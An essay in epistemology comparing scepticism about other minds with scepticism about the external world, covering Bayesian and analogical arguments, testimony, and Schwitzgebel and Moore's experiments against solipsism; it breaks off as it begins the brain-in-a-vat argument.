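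In *The Sceptic, The Outsider, and Other Minds*, Anita Avramides (2022) argues that philosophers usually state a sceptical problem about the external world first and then apply it to minds, and so miss an important difference between our concepts of mind and body. She thinks that those who answer the sceptic with inference and those who answer with perception both make this mistake. In earlier work, which Eilan discusses, she argued that caring for one another comes first, and that people don't assure themselves that a crying person isn't a zombie before they help. On her view, the belief that others exist is part of the framework for this care and not knowledge. Eilan agrees that our commitment to others is practical, but sees no reason why it can't also be knowledge.

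None of this is a difference in evidence. Neither the size of the loss nor acknowledgement changes Ben's grounds for believing that Anna is in pain. Children comfort their dolls, and their attitude may be just like an attitude towards a soul. But if they believe that the doll is hurt, they are wrong. Whether Anna is in pain is likewise a matter of fact, which Ben's treatment of her can't settle. Cavell would answer that the sceptic's mistake is to keep demanding evidence at this point. That may be good advice about how to live with Anna, but it doesn't answer whether she feels anything.

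These differences do affect how Ben should act while he is unsure. Fetching cold water for Anna wastes a minute if she feels nothing, but ignoring her wrongs her if she is in pain. This gives him a reason to act on the belief that she is in pain even when his evidence is fairly weak. He can't wrong a table by doubting it, so the two cases would differ in this way even if his evidence for her pain were exactly as strong as his evidence for the table.

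## Comparing the two inferences with probabilities

Whether Ben's evidence for Anna's pain is as strong as his evidence for the table depends on how well other hypotheses could explain each. Philosophers who think the two beliefs are alike usually treat both as inferences to the best explanation, in which Ben accepts a hypothesis because it explains what he observes better than its rivals do. Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, can then measure the strength of both inferences. Nobody knows the actual probabilities, so the numbers below are illustrations, and only their pattern matters.

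### Two explanations of the same form

Robert Pargetter argued for other minds in this way in 1984. Stemmer (1987), in *The Hypothesis of Other Minds*, describes his example of a man with a deep cut in his hand. The man looks pale and tense, clutches the hand, groans and complains that it hurts. Pargetter thought the best explanation was that the man is in pain, and that his pain is much like ours would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reasoning resembles a physicist's reason for believing in electrons. Pargetter considered three rival explanations and found them all implausible:

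- God is working other people like puppets.
- I am the only person whose behaviour comes from mental states.
- Other people have mental states, but of an entirely different nature from mine.

This evidence does not include Ben's own feelings, which Pargetter counted as an advantage. Ben is therefore not generalising from one person, and he can extend the inference to animals and to people whose behaviour or feelings are very unlike his.

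Hasan's *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (2018) sets out a parallel argument for the external world that Jonathan Vogel gave in 1990. Vogel considered a version of the vat story in which a computer has a file for every object we believe in. Suppose Ben feels wind from the window and sees a sheet of paper slide across his desk. In the vat story, a "wind" file gives him the feeling and activates a "paper" file, which gives him the sight. Since the computer copies every causal link in the ordinary account, the story seems to explain his experience equally well.

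Vogel replied that the computer needs extra rules. Two objects can't be in the same place at the same time, and he took this to follow from what it is to be in a place. The computer's files have some other property that stands in for place, such as a magnetic one, and nothing about magnetism prevents two files from sharing it. The sceptic therefore has to add a rule that they never do. Similarly, one side of a triangle is always shorter than the other two together, but this needn't hold for the numbers that stand in for distances in a computer unless something ensures it. Vogel concluded that real objects give a better explanation because they leave fewer regularities unexplained.

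### What orderly evidence rules out

The evidence counts decisively against some sceptical hypotheses. Suppose that strong solipsism is true, so that only Ben's mind exists, and that nothing governs which experience he has next. Ben puts a cup on the table, then looks away and back 20 times, and finds the cup every time. If anything could happen, the chance of finding it would be one half each time, so the chance of finding it all 20 times would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If there is a real cup, the result is almost certain.

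The likelihood ratio is therefore about a million to one in favour of the cup. Even if Ben had started a thousand times more confident in this kind of solipsism than in real cups, he would now be about a thousand times more confident in real cups.

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, makes a similar point about vats. He programmed a computer to fill a grid of a thousand by a thousand dots with random colours, and the 200 images it produced all looked like static on an old television. Nearly all possible sequences of experiences would be just as meaningless. So if Ben supposes only that a machine is stimulating his brain, and nothing about the machine's purpose, he has no reason to expect experiences like seeing a room with a table in it.

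A sceptic can object that a real physical world might also have been chaotic. Huemer agrees, and adds to the ordinary hypothesis the claim that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. He points out that the vat story needs the same addition, because a brain, a vat and a computer are lasting objects too. But in the vat story these objects are not the ones Ben seems to see, so their stability doesn't explain why his cup stays where he left it.

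This answer works less well against a solipsist, who believes in neither a vat nor a computer. He can reply that if believers in objects may add laws to their hypothesis, he may add laws to his.

The same test can be applied to Anna. Suppose Ben asks her 20 yes-or-no questions to which he knows the answers, such as whether it is raining, and she gets them all right. If nothing guided her voice, the chance of this would again be about one in a million. But sceptics about other minds accept that something guides her voice, since even a zombie has a working brain, which takes in the question and produces the answer.

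### Stories built to fit

A careful sceptic fixes the vat story by adding that the scientists want to give Ben the experiences of an ordinary life and have the equipment to do it. The story then predicts everything he has experienced, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as with the zombie story, and any reason to prefer one hypothesis must come from the priors.

Huemer argues that the repair has a cost, because each added detail makes the story less probable before any evidence comes in. Suppose, for illustration, that Ben starts out undecided between real objects and some kind of vat:

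| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the orderly experiences if it is true | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects that obey laws | 1 in 2 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 in 2 |
| A vat machine that might produce anything | 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million |
| A vat machine set up to produce just these experiences | 1 in 2 million | 1 | 1 in 2 million |

The last hypothesis is a special case of the one above it. Its prior is the probability of a vat multiplied by the probability that a vat would be set up in this way. The sceptic has moved the small number from one column to another without changing the product.

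Huemer compares this with a philosopher in 1787 who hears of Newton's law of gravity and proposes instead that God moves the planets directly and happens to choose the orbits that astronomers have observed. The claim that God moves the planets fits any orbits, so it gives no reason to expect the observed ones, and adding that he chose those orbits just assumes what the theory was supposed to explain.

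The one-in-a-million figure depends on the assumption that the machine has no tendency to produce one experience over another. Huemer thinks it is better to ask what the scientists might want and be able to do. They might prefer to give the brain pleasure, a work of art, or the sensation of purple. Their computer might lag, and their programs might have bugs. He thinks only a narrow range of aims and abilities would lead to a flawless simulation of a rather dull life, but he doesn't estimate how narrow. If one group of scientists in a hundred would produce such a simulation, the table would give odds of about 100 to 1 against the vat, rather than a million to 1.

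### Whether solipsism is simpler

A solipsist can make the same kind of repair by saying that only Ben's experiences exist, and that they follow laws which ensure that Ben finds the cup whenever he looks back. This hypothesis predicts what Ben sees, and it seems very simple, since it involves just one kind of thing. It also avoids the unanswered question of how brains made of matter could give rise to experiences.

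Russell, by contrast, argued that an external world is the simpler hypothesis, because real cats explain our experience of cats more simply than dreams do. *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* objects that a real external world contains billions of people, many more billions of artefacts, and even more natural things. If simplicity means having fewer things, Russell's hypothesis is about as far from simple as possible.

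But scientists don't usually count things in this way. Astronomers believe in vast numbers of galaxies because a few laws then account for a great many specks of light. If we count rules, the solipsist does badly, because he needs the same physics as everyone else to predict what he will see through a telescope. His theory is all of physics plus the claim that none of the things it describes exist, and that claim doesn't shorten any calculation.

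The solipsist may answer that how much work it takes to predict experience is a separate question from how many kinds of thing exist. This is fair, and a tie on the first question would leave him ahead on the second. But a materialist, who thinks experiences are physical, also believes in only one kind of thing. The solipsist can then only object that nobody knows how matter produces experience. A person who knew nothing of electricity couldn't say how a laptop proves theorems either, but would be wrong to conclude that it probably doesn't run on electricity. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who understood the circuits would understand how the laptop produces the proofs, whereas some philosophers think that a complete account of the brain would still not explain why pain hurts. But the solipsist also leaves something unexplained, since he has a law that Ben will see the cup and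 can't say why the law holds.

### How much better the ordinary explanation is

Vogel tried to explain what real objects add, but Hasan thinks his argument fails against a demon who imagines an entire world. Anyone who imagines two cups on a table must imagine them in different places, and anyone who imagines a triangle must imagine one that obeys the rules of geometry. These regularities therefore need no extra explanation if the demon imagines the objects, just as they need none if the objects are real. Even for real objects, the rule that two of them can't share a place may depend on forces between their particles, and if so, it isn't a necessary truth.

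Hasan relies instead on how things look from different positions. A round plate looks elliptical from most angles and circular from only a few. From a moving train, nearby bushes rush past while a distant barn hardly moves. If there are objects with stable shapes, one set of geometrical rules explains all these appearances, whereas a sceptic who supposes there are computer files instead seems to need a separate link between each input and each appearance.

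The sceptic can avoid this by having the computer, or the demon, store a description of a world and work out how it would look. Laurence BonJour observed that this story can explain the experiences only if the ordinary account would also have explained them, because it copies that account. It also needs a mechanism that turns the description into experiences. BonJour was tentative about this objection, since an all-powerful God could hardly fail to produce the right experiences. But that explanation would still need God in addition to the description.

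Some defences of the external world penalise this addition. In *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism*, Tomoji Shogenji applies the methods statisticians use to choose between models, which reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for each number that can be adjusted to make it fit. He argues that sceptical models have an extra adjustable part, the process that deceives us. Schupbach (2018), reviewing the book, replies that the sceptic can specify this process completely at the start, leaving nothing to adjust. By Shogenji's count, the sceptical model is then as complex as the external-world model.

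The reply succeeds against that way of counting, but Huemer's argument still applies. The sceptic could have specified very many deceptions, so any fully specified one should have a low prior probability.

Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, accepts that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors and asks how much this helps against scepticism. Ben might live in an ordinary world, in a simulation built by people in an ordinary world, in a simulation built by people who are themselves in a simulation, and so on without end. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they have to get smaller as the layers increase, and the ordinary world gets the highest. But they may get smaller slowly. If each hypothesis has nine tenths of the probability of the one before it, the ordinary world has a probability of only 1 in 10, and the simulations together have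 the rest. If each has one tenth of the probability of the one before it, the ordinary world has a probability of 9 in 10.

Bradley concludes that simplicity favours the ordinary world, but only weakly. Huemer's list of what could go wrong with a simulation gives some reason to think that the numbers fall quickly, but doesn't show how quickly. Ben's case for the table is therefore good but less secure than it first appears, because it depends on judgements about priors that a determined sceptic can dispute.

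### Generalising from one mind

Pargetter wanted to treat Anna's pain in the same way, without relying on what Ben knows of his own. Andrew Melnyk argued in 1994 that this can't be done, because behaviour by itself gives an ordinary person too little reason to believe in another mind. A wince and a groan may show that something inside Anna responds to injury, but Ben gets the idea that it hurts from his own injuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the comparison with electrons fails here, because physicists don't rely on knowing what it is like to be an electron.

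If Melnyk is right, Ben's evidence again includes the connection he has found between injury and pain in himself, so he again faces the objection that he is generalising from one case. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how serious this objection could be. Suppose we know nothing about how often something happens, so that every frequency is equally probable to start with. If it then happens in all of *n* trials, the probability that it will happen in the next one is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

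Ben has looked for his cup 100 times and found it 100 times. By Laplace's rule, the probability that he will find it next time is 101/102, or about 99 per cent. Finding it again would raise the probability further. But he has examined only one human body from the inside, his own, so the rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next one he meets has a mind, and he can never add a second case.

Even 2/3 may be too high. The rule assumes that the trial could have gone either way. The online entry *observation selection effect* gives the example of a telephone poll, which reaches only people who have telephones and may therefore overestimate how wealthy people are. Ben's survey of minds has the same fault in an extreme form, because only someone with a mind can check whether he has one. Every creature that checked would find a mind, whether a hundred bodies in a thousand had minds or all of them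 did. So Ben learns nothing about the proportion from finding that he has a mind, and the probability for the next body stays at its starting value of 1/2.

A possible reply to the argument is that Ben may be more likely to exist as a thinker if more bodies have minds. Anyone who accepts this gets back the 2/3. But both numbers are far below the confidence people have that their friends have minds.

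The contrast with the cup is less clear than it seems. Ben has confirmed 100 times only that he has the experience of seeing a cup when he looks, which an orderly solipsist also expects. He has never compared one of these experiences with a cup outside his experience. He therefore has no checked cases from which to estimate how often such experiences come from real objects, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2. Sampling alone would give him slightly less support for tables than for minds. People who believe in tables rely on explanation instead, so the question is whether Ben can do the same for minds while using his own case as evidence.

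### Replies to the single-case objection

Ayer replied in 1956 that Ben has more than one case. Ben has hurt himself hundreds of times, in many different circumstances, and has felt pain each time. All these cases involve one person, but Melnyk points out that good inductions often start from cases that have something in common. For example, everyone who has dropped a stone has done so in or near our solar system.

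Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson answered in 1972 that the many cases support a different conclusion from the one Ben needs. He may infer from them that many human actions go with feelings, but that would be true even if all the feelings were his and half the bodies in the street had none. He needs to know that *each* body that behaves like his has feelings of its own, and his evidence for that comes from only one body. By Laplace's rule, 100 painful injuries give a probability of 101/102 that his own next injury will hurt, but they don't raise the probability that Anna's will.

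Hyslop and Jackson defended the inference by arguing that we need many cases only to establish a causal connection, so one case is enough if it can establish the connection by itself. Their example was scientists inferring the spectrum of helium in the sun from the spectrum of helium on Earth. In *Analogies and Other Minds*, Benham similarly argues that critics who object to this analogy for having a single instance misunderstand how analogies work, but allows that the argument has other difficulties.

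Hyslop later added that Ben can assume that like causes have like effects, but not that like effects have like causes. A fire and a piece of burnt toast can set off the same alarm, and Anna's wince might have a purely physical cause. On this version of the argument, Ben finds that certain states of his brain cause pain. Anna's brain goes into the same sort of states when she scalds her hand, so they cause pain in her too.

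The inference now depends on whether Ben has identified the whole cause. He can test much of this on himself. His pain occurs in either hand and in any room, and it stops when an anaesthetic blocks the nerves. The one thing he can't vary is that all of this happens in him. A sceptic could say that this is part of the cause, but would have to explain what difference it makes, since being Ben is not a chemical or electrical property that could affect what a brain does.

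### Two urns and a common ancestor

Elliott Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, compares two minds to two urns of coloured balls. How much we can learn about one urn by drawing a green ball from the other depends mainly on how the urns are related. Sober thought philosophers had wrongly focused on the number of balls drawn.

Suppose he draws 100 balls from the first urn and all are green. If someone filled the urns independently, Laplace's method leaves the probability that the next ball from the second urn is green at 1/2. If someone filled both urns from one well-mixed barrel, the probability is 101/102. If these two possibilities are equally likely, the probability is the average of the two, about 3/4. A thousand more green balls from the first urn would hardly change that, but a reliable report that both urns were filled from one barrel would raise it a great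 deal.

Sober concludes that the single-case objection relies on the assumption that Ben's mind and Anna's are independent. That is a claim about the world, and the sceptic needs a reason to accept it as much as anyone needs a reason to deny it. In everyday reasoning, people generalise from their own case for some traits but not others. Someone who has a navel rightly expects others to have one, but someone who owns a purple bow tie should not expect others to own one.

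According to Sober, Ben and Anna are related urns because they have common ancestors. Suppose a scald makes both wince, and Ben's wince comes from pain. Anna's might come from pain too, or from some other mechanism. If their distant ancestors had neither mechanism, the hypothesis that both feel pain requires only one evolutionary change, which both could have inherited, while the hypothesis that their mechanisms differ requires at least two.

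Biologists use this kind of parsimony to reconstruct family trees. Sober justifies it with likelihoods, under three assumptions: inheritance makes descendants more likely to have a trait if their ancestors had it, no outcome is certain or impossible, and lines evolve independently after they split. These assumptions imply that Ben is more likely to have pain if Anna has pain than if she has the other mechanism, so his pain is evidence for hers.

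Sober claims only that Ben's case raises the probability that Anna is in pain. He doesn't say by how much, or whether the result is above one half. To know that pain runs in families, Ben may need at least tentative opinions about who else feels it, so Sober doesn't start from the radical sceptic's position that Ben has no idea whether anyone else feels anything. The argument also relies on ancestors, which are physical things, so Ben can use it only after accepting an external world.

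It also has limits that are not explicit in Russell's postulate of analogy or Mill's argument. If biologists discovered that Anna's winces depended on different nerve processes from Ben's, Ben could lose his reason to suppose that she feels the same. Computers and visitors from other planets share no ancestors with Ben, so Sober thinks Ben can't extrapolate to them from himself, though Ben might have other reasons to think they have minds.

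Schwitzgebel and Pober reach a different conclusion about the visitors in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They argue that if aliens behaved in sophisticated ways but were not conscious, humans would be implausibly lucky to be conscious. They make an exception for machines that people have designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. The appeal to luck faces the same difficulty as Ben's survey of minds, since a species without consciousness could not notice its bad luck. A better version of the argument would be that similar creatures should not differ for no reason, which is close to Hyslop's principle about causes.

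### What pain adds to the explanation

Pargetter faces another difficulty, which doesn't depend on the number of cases. If Anna's nerves explain everything she does, her pain seems to explain none of it.

Stemmer developed this objection in 1987. The best explanation has to account for all the evidence, including what physiologists know. Cutting certain nerves, for example, often reduces the groaning of a person who has hurt his hand. Pargetter therefore has to believe in states of the nervous system as well as pains. But if we suppose that the injury produces a state of the nervous system and that this state produces the groans, we can leave out the pain and predict exactly the same groans. Stemmer concludes that the hypothesis without pains is better because it is simpler and explains as much.

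This objection shows an important difference between the vat and zombie hypotheses. The scientists with the vat have to imitate a world that isn't there, so Huemer can count every detail of the imitation against the sceptic's hypothesis. A sceptic about Anna's pain doesn't need to add such details. Her nerves would work the same way whether or not she felt anything, and people who believe she is in pain already accept that her nerves produce her winces. So even the vague hypothesis that Anna has a normal body and no experiences predicts her behaviour as well as the ordinary hypothesis does.

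Stemmer's conclusion can't be right as it stands, though, because the same reasoning would remove Ben's own pain. Stemmer accepts this, holding that when he is in pain, he is merely in a neurological state. But besides winces and groans, Ben's evidence includes the fact that his hand hurts when he scalds it. If a pain is just a state of the nervous system, then Stemmer hasn't left out Anna's pain, because he has kept the state. If it is something more, then an explanation that mentions only the nervous system doesn't explain all of Ben's evidence.

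### How the answer depends on the theory of mind

How much Anna's pain explains depends on what pains are, and philosophers hold very different views:

- Some think that a pain is a state of the brain. Anna's pain then causes her wince, because the brain state does. Evidence for the state is evidence for the pain, and the inference is as ordinary as a doctor's inference to an infection.
- Functionalists think that a pain is whatever state plays a certain role, such as responding to injury and causing winces. If they are right, a functional duplicate of a person in pain is in pain, and there could be no zombies.
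- Some dualists think that a pain is not physical but acts on the brain. Without it Anna would behave differently, unless something else took its place, so each sensible thing that she does is evidence of a mind. But then some events in her brain would lack sufficient physical causes, and physiologists haven't found any such events.
- Other dualists think that brain processes cause pains and that pains cause nothing. Anna's behaviour would be exactly the same without them, and the likelihood ratio between pain and no pain is 1.

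Hyslop denied that any theory of mind has an advantage in supporting belief in other minds, even though the first two views seem to make other minds no more mysterious than tables. He has a point, because Ben has to know that a theory is true before he can use it. A sceptic will ask how Ben discovered that the state he finds painful is painful in everyone who has it. A functionalist can answer that this is true by definition, but Ben might then wonder whether what he feels when he scalds his hand is the state the functionalist has defined.

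David Chalmers, who defends the possibility of zombies, accepted an inference to the best explanation in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he wrote that we are unlikely to find a better answer to the problem of other minds. He accepted it even though the argument from behaviour looks hopeless if pains have no effects.

The inference can work for someone with Ben's view if he changes what he is trying to explain. He can explain Anna's wince without pain, but his own experience still needs an explanation. Whenever his brain is in a certain state, his hand hurts, and he can explain this regularity by supposing that a law connects brain states of that kind with pain. A law that applies to every brain is simpler than one that applies only to his, which would have to single out his brain in some way. Pargetter's hypothesis that I am unique fits the evidence, but it is less simple because it needs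 an exception to the law and gives no reason for one.

The prior probability of this exception decides the comparison, and the evidence that Laplace's rule counts doesn't change that probability. Ben can't become more confident that Anna is in pain by watching her wince another hundred times, since a zombie would wince too. But he can by learning that her hand's nerves, her spinal cord and her brain work as his do. Each similarity rules out a difference that a sceptic might have given as the reason the law applies to Ben and not to her.

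## Evidence for something beyond oneself: voices, memory tests and chess

Ben can find out that Anna's nerves work like his only if he already trusts his senses and a good deal of physiology. Two projects concern what someone could find out about anything beyond himself if he trusted only his own experience, memory and reasoning.

### A reliable voice

Everett (2000), in *Other voices, other minds*, assumes that memory, deduction and induction are trustworthy. He does not try to answer a sceptic who doubts these too, because he thinks nobody could. His argument depends on what he calls second-order induction, which generalises about statements instead of things. Suppose Ben has checked many statements in an encyclopaedia and found them all true. He has reason to think the ones he hasn't checked are also true. If one of them is that all ravens are black, he has reason to believe it, even if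 he is blind and has never come across a raven.

Everett applies the same reasoning to speech. In his example, a man called Denny Stampe says that there is a chicken in the truck. The listener, Ben, starts out knowing about trucks and chickens but not about minds. For all he knows, Stampe is a robot and his words are only noises. Ben looks in the truck and finds a chicken. After thousands of matches like this, he has worked out what most of Stampe's noises go with, and he finds that Stampe, interpreted this way, is usually right. One day Stampe says, "I am in pain." Ben can't check this, but it comes from a source whose statements are usually true, so he has some reason to believe it. Everett compares this with inferring that the far side of the moon has craters because the near side has them.

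Everett thinks this improves on the argument from analogy, in which Ben has only his own case to generalise from. Here Ben can collect as many true statements as he likes before drawing any conclusion about Stampe's mind. The argument also avoids the circularity Russell saw in relying on what other people say, because Ben doesn't assume a person is behind the voice. He treats the voice like a barometer, which he can learn to rely on without knowing what is inside.

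Some philosophers have raised a charge of circularity specific to other minds. Gomes, in *Testimony and Other Minds*, quotes H. H. Price's 1938 objection that communication is by definition a relation between minds, so anyone who believes that somebody is telling him something must already have reason to believe in another mind. Gomes replies that when Anna tells Ben she is tired, he may need to know that she is a thinker in order to learn from her, but he needn't know it beforehand. He learns both facts together, much as someone who sees a pig in the garden learns both that there is a pig and that he is perceiving.

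Parrott (2025), in *Expression, testimony, and other minds*, argues that this reply works only if learning from people's words is like perceiving. On the view Parrott favours, telling somebody something is giving them an assurance, so Ben has to recognise that Anna intends to inform him before he can take her word for anything. He recognises this from her expressive behaviour. Everett doesn't need to settle this dispute, because at the start his listener is reading an instrument, not taking anybody's word, and the question is how far he can trust it on matters where he has never tested it.

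### Whether the voice is right about feelings

Everett points out that other people can tell Ben he is about to feel pain, and that he can discover they are right. Ben's record of true statements therefore includes some about feelings, but only his own. Everett has replaced a sample of one mind with a very large sample of statements. However many of these Ben checks, none will be about what somebody else feels, which is what he wants to know.

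Everett can answer that every induction goes beyond the cases somebody has checked, including the one about the moon. The moon induction is good because whatever hit the near side would probably have hit the far side too. Ben needs a similar reason to think that what makes Stampe right about chickens also makes him right about his pains. Stampe is right about chickens because he has working eyes and no wish to mislead. Everett says everyone seems ideally placed to know whether he has thoughts and feelings, but this is true only of someone who has them. A zombie Stampe would also have working eyes and be right about chickens, but he would be wrong whenever he said he felt pain. Stampe's record on chickens is therefore equally likely whether or not he feels anything.

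Everett claims only that Ben has some reason to believe Stampe. Ben doesn't know how Stampe works, and for such a listener, the fact that a source has nearly always been right probably does count a little in favour of its next claim. A driver whose navigation system had given correct directions for years wouldn't believe it if it announced that it was tired, but he knows roughly how it works. Everett accepts that trusting a source in this way can lead to false beliefs, since he thinks a small child may rationally believe in Santa Claus because its parents say he exists.

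### Reaching the world through other minds

Everett then repeats the argument with a weaker starting point. Ben now assumes only that there are patterns in his experience, not that there are trucks or chickens, and Stampe may be a hallucination. Ben can still notice that the sounds "here is an apple" come before a round, red appearance, and learn that this apparent person is usually right. If the apparent person then says that he exists independently of Ben's thoughts, Ben has reason to believe that too.

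If this works, Ben can infer another mind from his own experience without first establishing that the other person has a body. Russell's order, with bodies first and minds second, is then not the only possible one. Everett concludes that people learn about physical objects through other minds, or at least through something outside themselves that tells the truth.

Everett thinks the argument for physical objects is weaker than the argument for other minds. Anna is better placed than Ben to say whether she has feelings, but no better placed to say whether matter exists. Ben could ask philosophers, but they disagree. Everett adds that there may be other arguments for physical objects, such as that they best explain the regularities in our experience. So he has shown, at most, that minds come first for someone who relies on testimony. Berkeley could accept the whole argument for other minds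 and still deny matter.

A dream is a harder case. Suppose a figure in Ben's dream is always right about what lies behind the next door, and then says she is not part of his dream. Ben has just the sort of evidence Everett describes, but her claim is false. As with pain, her record doesn't cover what she is now claiming, since she has only been right about doors. Still, if she is always right about the doors and Ben never is, it looks as though something other than his conscious mind knows, or decides, what is behind them.

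### Testing solipsism by experiment

In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Alan Moore looked for evidence that would refute radical solipsism. This is the view that only one's own conscious experience exists, so there are no physical objects, no other minds, and not even an unconscious part of one's own mind. Schwitzgebel, who was the test subject, allowed himself introspection, his existing concepts, ordinary standards of scientific reasoning, and memories going back to the start of the experiments. He did not assume that anything had existed the day before.

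A solipsist needn't claim to control his experiences. Schwitzgebel tried to draw the queen of clubs from a pack by force of will and got the ten of diamonds. He thought this proved nothing against solipsism, because experiences could follow their own laws or be partly random, like the colours people see when they close their eyes. But if his conscious mind is all that exists, nothing should calculate better than he does, retain what he has forgotten, or outwit him. He and Moore tested all three predictions in one day.

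In the first experiment, Schwitzgebel used a spreadsheet that marked numbers as prime or not prime. Strictly, he assumed only that he seemed to be using one. He generated 20 numbers between 1000 and 4000, leaving out multiples of 2, 3 and 5, and spent about two seconds guessing whether each was prime. He ran the spreadsheet, then worked out the answers by hand. He did the same with 20 Roman numerals.

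For the second test, Moore read out 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled as many as he could, then tried to pick out the 20 from a list of 40. They repeated this with 20 groups of three letters, after a two-minute delay. Each time, Moore then showed him what he said was the original list.

In the third experiment, Schwitzgebel and Moore played 20 games of chess at about five seconds a move. Moore had said he was good at chess, and Schwitzgebel believed he himself was terrible.

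The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference in ability or retention.

| Test | Schwitzgebel's result | Result for comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, ordinary numerals | 11 of 20 correct | Spreadsheet: 19 of 20 | 0.008 |
| Primes, Roman numerals | 13 of 20 correct | Spreadsheet: 19 of 20 | 0.044 |
| Three-digit numbers, recalled | 7 of 20 | Moore's list: 20 of 20 | below 0.001 |
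| Three-digit numbers, recognised | 14 of 20 | Moore's list: 20 of 20 | below 0.05 |
| Letter groups, recalled | 8 of 20 | Moore's list: 20 of 20 | below 0.001 |
| Letter groups, recognised | 18 of 20 | Moore's list: 20 of 20 | not significant |
| Chess | 2 wins, 1 stalemate | Moore: 17 wins | below 0.001 |

The spreadsheet's two apparent errors were probably Schwitzgebel's. He later found that he had made one mistake in long division and another in converting a Roman numeral. Schwitzgebel and Moore's *The External World* (2011) describes an earlier trial in which Schwitzgebel guessed 13 of 20 numbers correctly and his hand calculations confirmed all 20 of the spreadsheet's answers.

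### Why the results count against solipsism

A radical solipsist has to say that the word "prime" appears beside a number because of a law that connects one experience directly with another. Such laws may well exist. For example, the colour of an afterimage depends on the colour of the bright patch seen just before it. But that law connects features that are present in the two experiences. The numeral 1867 looks no more like 3023, which is also prime, than like 1387, which isn't, and a Roman numeral looks different from all three. A law for the word "prime" would have to depend on whether the number is prime, which Schwitzgebel could find out only by laborious division. It is much easier to suppose that something did the calculation.

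The memory test needs an extra step, because Schwitzgebel could not check Moore's list against items he had forgotten. Moore had therefore produced each list by a rule, which he revealed only at the end. The numbers were the decimal digits of 1 divided by 2012, without the opening zeros, and the letters were every other letter of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that the lists followed these rules. All seven numbers he had remembered were on the list, which would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the original list had followed the same rule. If it had, it also contained the other 13 numbers, and something had preserved them even though he had forgotten them.

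The paper puts the chance of such a coincidence at about one in a million, even if Moore could have picked from a billion simple rules. The calculation allows for only one order of the remembered items. If any order is allowed, the chance for the numbers is nearer one in 2,500, which is still small, and the letters had to fit a rule as well.

An accident in an earlier trial makes the case stronger. Schwitzgebel (2011) reported on his blog that Moore had said the numbers came from 1 divided by 1939, the year of G. E. Moore's lecture "Proof of an External World". When Schwitzgebel did the division, only the first six digits matched the list. He then tried 1 divided by 1938, and all 60 digits matched. The list followed a rule that Moore had not announced, which makes it harder for a solipsist to claim that his own mind invented the list to suit whatever rule Moore announced.

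In the chess games, Schwitzgebel kept facing moves he had not foreseen but could later see were good. He thought the best explanation was an intelligence that was better than his and trying to beat him.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel may have calculated the primes, stored the lists and chosen the chess moves. He and Moore answer that radical solipsism denies that there is an unconscious part, so the objection concedes that the view is false. This is correct, but their argument targets only radical solipsism. It does not rule out a wider solipsism on which Ben's mind, conscious and unconscious, is the whole universe. On that view, part of Ben's mind would play chess at master level, but he could never use that skill when he needed it.

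They give a similar answer to the suggestion that Schwitzgebel lost on purpose. If the wish to lose was unconscious, something exists besides his conscious experience. If it was conscious, he should have noticed it, but he noticed a wish to win instead.

He could also be dreaming. He replies that when people dream of losing at chess, the moves are usually vague or absurd. If a dream contained one strong and surprising move after another, something outside the dreamer's conscious mind would have to be finding them.

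The solipsist can also defend stranger laws of experience. In the memory test, sounds that Schwitzgebel heard at the beginning might directly cause what he saw at the end, with nothing in between to carry the information. He and Moore find this strained but not impossible. A solipsist who borrows all of physics would predict every result in the table. Schwitzgebel and Moore object that such a solipsist only copies the rival theory's predictions, but that objection doesn't depend on the experiments. So the experiments count against a solipsist who believes in a few simple laws of experience, but not against one who borrows all of physics.

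### What the winner might be

The memory test is evidence of something that keeps its properties while nobody is aware of them, as people suppose tables do, and a sheet of paper would be enough to explain the result. The chess games are evidence of something that reasons well. Ben could use both results in the same way, by asking what would best explain them. To that extent, they support the view that the gaps to other minds and to physical objects are of the same kind.

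But the games support only the claim that something reasons well, not that it feels anything, since a zombie Moore, with no experiences, would also have won 17 games. Schwitzgebel and Moore point out that a chess program could have beaten Schwitzgebel as easily. They rightly say that this doesn't affect their argument against radical solipsism, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether Moore has experiences. The spreadsheet also outperformed Schwitzgebel, and hardly anyone thinks that it felt anything.

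Schwitzgebel retells the experiments in *The Weirdness of the World* and writes that they establish "almost nothing" about the nature of the external world, except that it can host intelligence and keep its properties for a few hours. It could still be material, divine, a demon or an unconscious part of himself. Even so, he tentatively concludes that Moore exists and is a friend.

In a joking postscript, Moore agrees that he exists but says he can't yet conclude that Schwitzgebel does, because in these experiments Moore himself appears to be a chess-playing god. This illustrates a limit of the method, which can reveal only things that do better than the person using it. If Anna were worse than Ben at arithmetic, memory and chess, a scald would hurt her just as much, but none of these tests would give him evidence of her mind.

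Everett's argument does better in this respect. Anna can tell Ben that her hand hurts even if she plays chess badly, and her statement is about what he wants to know. The argument's weakness is that her record on other subjects gives him little reason to trust her on this one. The best reason he could add is that he is usually in pain when he says "I am in pain". But that reason comes from his own case, so he would again be relying on the argument from analogy that Everett had hoped to replace.

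## Knowing structure and knowing what an experience is like

Schwitzgebel's experiments left open whether the world beyond him consists of matter, a demon's thoughts or something else. David Chalmers has argued that this hardly matters for most everyday beliefs. If a computer has produced all of Ben's experiences, Ben may be wrong about what tables ultimately consist of, but he is still right that there is a table in front of him. Chalmers does not defend beliefs about Anna's pain in the same way.

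### Hands in a vat

The sceptic's argument about the vat goes like this:

1. Ben can't know that he is not a brain in a vat.
2. If he can't know that, he can't know that he has hands.
3. So he doesn't know that he has hands.

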